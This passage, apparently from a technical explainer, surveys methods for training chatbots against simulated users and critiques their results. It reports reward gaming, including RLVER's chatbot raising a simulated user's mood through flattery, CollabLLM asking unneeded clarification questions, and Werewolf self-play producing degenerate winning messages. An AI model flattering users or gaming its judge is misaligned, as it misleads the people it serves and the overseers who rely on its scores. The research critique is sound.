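The last row averages over simulated users who could all have sent the same request. Giving every turn the same credit also produces −0.075 and 0.075, but only when averaged over many conversations. Averaging over more conversations doesn't remove the judge's error. Simulated continuations give a less noisy estimate, but they take more computation, and the estimate can only be as accurate as the simulator.

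### CollabLLM

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on estimates of future value. GPT-4o-mini simulated the user. Its instructions gave it a hidden goal and told it to imitate the style of the user's earlier messages. For each candidate reply, the simulator and the model continued the conversation for a few turns, and a program scored the result:

R = task success − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + judge's score for engagement

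The constant λ sets the cost of long conversations. Simulating two further turns gave a good balance between results and cost.

Wu and colleagues trained one version with PPO and another with DPO, which learned from pairs of replies ranked using the estimates. They first trained both versions on simulated conversations built from high-scoring replies. In the tasks, the model worked with a simulated user to recreate articles, write code and solve mathematics problems. For comparison, they also instructed the untrained model to ask questions.

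| Model | Articles (BLEU) | Code that passed | Correct maths answers | Interactivity on articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46 |
| Untrained, told to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% | 78 |
| DPO on new conversations | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92 |

The paper's headline 18.5% improvement in task performance is relative, and most answers to the mathematics problems were still wrong. The large rise in interactivity is weaker evidence because a language model judged it and the reward already included a similar judgment.

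The test with people is more convincing. Wu and colleagues had 201 crowdworkers each write a document with one of three assistants: the untrained model, the same model told to ask questions, or CollabLLM. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the untrained model, and people spent 10.4% less time. They rated 56.9% of the documents written with CollabLLM as very good, compared with 39.3% of those written with the untrained model.

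Wu and colleagues don't report any reward gaming, but the model learned to ask too many questions. On a separate question-answering test, it asked for clarification on 52.8% of ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% before training, but also on roughly 28% of clear ones, up from 10%. One crowdworker complained of having to repeat information. The problem was much milder than in the 2019 chatbot that kept asking the same question, probably because CollabLLM's reward depended on what the user's answers achieved as well as on engagement.

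### RLVER and the simulated user's mood

Some conversations have no program or document to check at the end. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a chatbot to give emotional support, using the simulated user's mood as the reward. DeepSeek-V3 played the user, with a persona, a background story, a goal and a hidden intention. After every reply from the chatbot, it reasoned about how the user would feel and updated an emotion score from 0 to 100. The final score, divided by 100, was the reward for a conversation of up to ten turns. One passage in the paper also describes the current score as a reward for each turn.

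The chatbot was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with PPO or GRPO on 500 scenarios. Half of the versions had to write out their reasoning before replying and got no reward if they broke the required format. The table shows average final emotion scores, first in emotional-support conversations and then in everyday chat. A conversation counted as a failure if the score ended below 10.

| Training | Emotional support | Failed support conversations | Everyday chat |
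|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO | 61.7 | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO with reasoning | 79.2 | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO | 68.3 | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO with reasoning | 72.0 | 10% | 53.0 |

The best version came close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 82.4 on emotional support, but it did not come close to Gemini's 83.3 on everyday chat. Its mathematics score fell only slightly, from 77.8 to 76.6.

Wang and colleagues call the emotion score verifiable because written reasoning explains each change, but a language model produces the score, and nobody can check it as they could the answer to a mathematics problem. DeepSeek-V3 simulated the user in both training and testing, and the main results include no conversations with people. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning which responses DeepSeek-V3 scores highly.

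One specific reason for concern is that in 66 of the 500 scenarios, the simulated user feels blameless and wants the chatbot to agree. A chatbot can raise this user's mood by agreeing, even if the user was at fault. Praise became much more common during training, and Wang and colleagues present this as part of a shift towards genuine empathy. But in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot that took people's side made them less willing to repair a relationship.

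Wang and colleagues argue that their model didn't game the reward, because its scores rose before its replies got longer and because it used more empathetic strategies. This evidence rules out simple padding, but the model could still have raised its scores through flattery. The researchers also found that versions without written reasoning tended towards dull, generic replies such as "I'm here for you".

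### One model in every role

A chatbot can also practise with copies of itself that keep learning. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this with a method called OMAR, in which a single model plays every participant in a conversation and each copy receives a different persona and goal. All participants write at the same time, then read each other's messages before the next turn.

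Qwen-2.5-7B was trained on about 3,200 social situations, such as a buyer and a seller who want different prices. At the end of each conversation, GPT-5 scored each participant on seven criteria, including whether it achieved its goal and what happened to the relationship. The sum of these scores was that participant's reward.

Training used PPO and assigned credit in two stages. At the end of each turn, PPO's critic predicts the conversation's final reward, and the algorithm uses these predictions to compute an advantage for each turn. It then treats that advantage as a reward at the turn's last word and distributes it among the turn's words. This avoids passing one final reward back through thousands of words in a single step, which Jiang and colleagues found too noisy. The turn's advantage still depends on how the conversation ends, unlike a judge's score for each reply.

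GPT-5-Chat scored 100 conversations between the trained and untrained models, and rated the trained model moderately higher on the criteria used in training. The improvement was larger on qualities that the reward did not measure directly, especially willingness to compromise. However, GPT-5-Chat is from the same family as the model that supplied the reward, and the paper reports no test with people.

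Jiang and colleagues also trained Qwen-3-4B to play Werewolf, a game in which a few hidden werewolves try to avoid being voted out by the other players. The winning side received a reward of 1 and the losing side 0, with a deduction for players eliminated early. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. Of the werewolves who survived, 59% hid their identity, compared with 35% of those eliminated. This gap is weak evidence of what they learned in training, since the other players are more likely to vote out a werewolf they have recognised.

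Werewolf makes reward gaming easy because one side wins however badly everyone plays. A winning player could repeat the game's instructions or mix several languages in one message and still get credit for it. Jiang and colleagues used three remedies:

- They first trained the model on good recorded conversations, including Werewolf games between human experts.
- GPT-5 checked whether every message was natural, reasonably argued and properly formatted. A message that failed got no positive reward, even if its side won.
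- They stopped training when many messages failed the check or the model's word choices became increasingly random.

Without these measures, training usually failed. Self-play also lacks the protection against language drift that Lewis and colleagues got from a fixed partner.

### Iterative Policy Optimization

A company with a working product may not need a simulator during training. Another team, Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, proposed a method called IterPO that learns from batches of logged conversations:

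1. Deploy the current policy and record complete conversations with their outcomes.
2. For each reply, add up the discounted rewards that followed it. Train a network, Q, to predict this total from the conversation so far and the reply.
3. Run ordinary single-reply GRPO with Q as the reward model.
4. Deploy the new policy and start again.

In the punctuation example, a trained Q would assign 0.77 to guessing and 0.855 to asking at γ = 0.9. GRPO would then favour asking without simulating the rest of the conversation.

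The main theorem assumes that, in every possible conversation state s, the new policy's replies have at least as high an average Q as the old policy's. Let V(s) be the old policy's expected future reward from s and V′(s) the new policy's, and let E′ average over the new policy's replies. Then

V(s) ≤ E′[Q(s, a)] = E′[r + γV(s₂)] ≤ E′[r + γr₂ + γ²V(s₃)] ≤ … ≤ V′(s)

where s₂ and s₃ are the next two states and r₂ is the next turn's reward. Each inequality applies the assumption one turn later, so an improvement in single replies adds up to an improvement in whole conversations.

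In practice, Q is an estimate, and GRPO raises the average over the logged conversations without guaranteeing an improvement in every state. Q may also be unreliable for replies unlike those in the log, so the method collects new conversations after each round. Q also depends on what the current policy would do next. If a chatbot asks about punctuation but ignores the answer, asking will look worthless, and training may stop the chatbot from asking before it learns to use the answer.

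The paper includes experiments as well as the proof. In six negotiation games, Qwen-2.5-7B played both the trained negotiator and its fixed partner. Training ran for four rounds of 400 conversations. The scores below combine the value of the deal with a discount for slow negotiations:

| Game | Untrained | GRPO on single turns | KTO on whole conversations | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling on Craigslist | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
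| Ultimatum game | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Deal or No Deal | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Job interview | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Project alliance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

IterPO did best in five games, but its lead on Craigslist was negligible. The clearest gain was in *Deal or No Deal*, the 2017 game with books, hats and balls, where the trained policy revealed its own values less often and made more use of what its partner had disclosed. Jiang and colleagues tested the method with a language model in place of real users, so the experiments support the training method but not the claim that it would work in a live product.

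### How simulated users differ from people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The tasks involved flights and shop orders, and the same GPT-5.2 agent served everyone. GPT-4o, one of the simulators, behaved quite differently from people:

| Share of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o |
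|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Uncertain | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulators tended to include names, order numbers and other details that people left out at first, and they complained less when something went wrong.

This could affect whether a policy learns to ask questions. If the simulator always mentions punctuation in its first message, asking about it only wastes a turn. Training with that simulator would not reward a chatbot for asking a question that real users need it to ask.

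Ratings from simulators are also unreliable. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did, by more than half the scale. Overrating every reply by the same amount would not harm training, but overrating only some kinds of reply would, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues found with simulated users who approved of harmful encouragement.

Replacing the judge with an automatic check of the database doesn't solve this either. People thought that 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check had succeeded, and that 33% of those that passed had failed or only partly succeeded. Some of this disagreement may come from known faults in the tasks.

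More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Zhou and colleagues also gave GPT-5-mini a persona based on their findings. Some of its behaviors became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100 on a sample of 50 tasks. The comparison is weakened by the fact that the people were also playing customers from written instructions.

Simulators may still be useful for ranking finished systems. *SimulatorArena* (2025) covers 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing. Simulators with profiles of users' backgrounds and writing styles reached a rank correlation of 0.7 with human judgments. But, as with overlap scores, a good correlation on existing systems doesn't make a simulator safe to use as a reward.

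### Meeting a different simulator

Wang and colleagues also tested their chatbot with a stricter simulated user, which was more reserved and accepted fewer of the chatbot's approaches. The best version's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6. A chatbot trained with the stricter user did worse with both, scoring 66.4 with the original user and 44.7 with the strict one. Wang and colleagues suggest that strict users gave too little useful feedback for a weak model to learn from.

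Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, isolated the simulator's effect. They trained several copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO and changed only the simulated user. One simulator was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model told to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on the human side of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Two language models scored each conversation, and every turn shared the resulting reward. The table gives average scores out of 100:

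| User in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| New simulator, fine-tuned on other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the role-player did almost as well as the other assistant when tested with that role-player, but scored about ten points lower with either fine-tuned simulator. In a separate comparison using a role-player that started from real opening messages, the gap widened as conversations got longer.

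Suh and colleagues then had 283 people compare pairs of assistants side by side over at least five turns of a writing task. People preferred the assistant trained with the role-player to the untrained one in 50.6% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. They preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator in 58.1%. The assistant trained with the role-player had gained 20 points when tested with that same partner and 12 points with unfamiliar simulators, but the judges in the test with unfamiliar simulators were the same two that had supplied the training reward. Changing the simulator exposes habits that suit only the training partner, but it can miss habits that suit the judges if they stay the same.

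Giving the role-player real opening messages or varied personalities helped on an automatic benchmark, though not as much as fine-tuning. A larger model brought a significant gain for the fine-tuned simulator but not for the role-player. The fine-tuned simulator was also harder for assistants to handle, but unlike with Wang and colleagues' strict user, its difficulty came from real people's messages. That may be why it helped, although the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

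Role-playing simulators can work. CollabLLM was trained with one, and people preferred the resulting model. Its reward included a check of the finished work and its base model was larger, but no experiment has separated the effects of these two differences. Fine-tuning a simulator on human conversations doesn't by itself make it realistic. In Zhou and colleagues' customer-service test, UserLM-8B, a simulator also fine-tuned on WildChat, resembled people less than most of the general models did and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.
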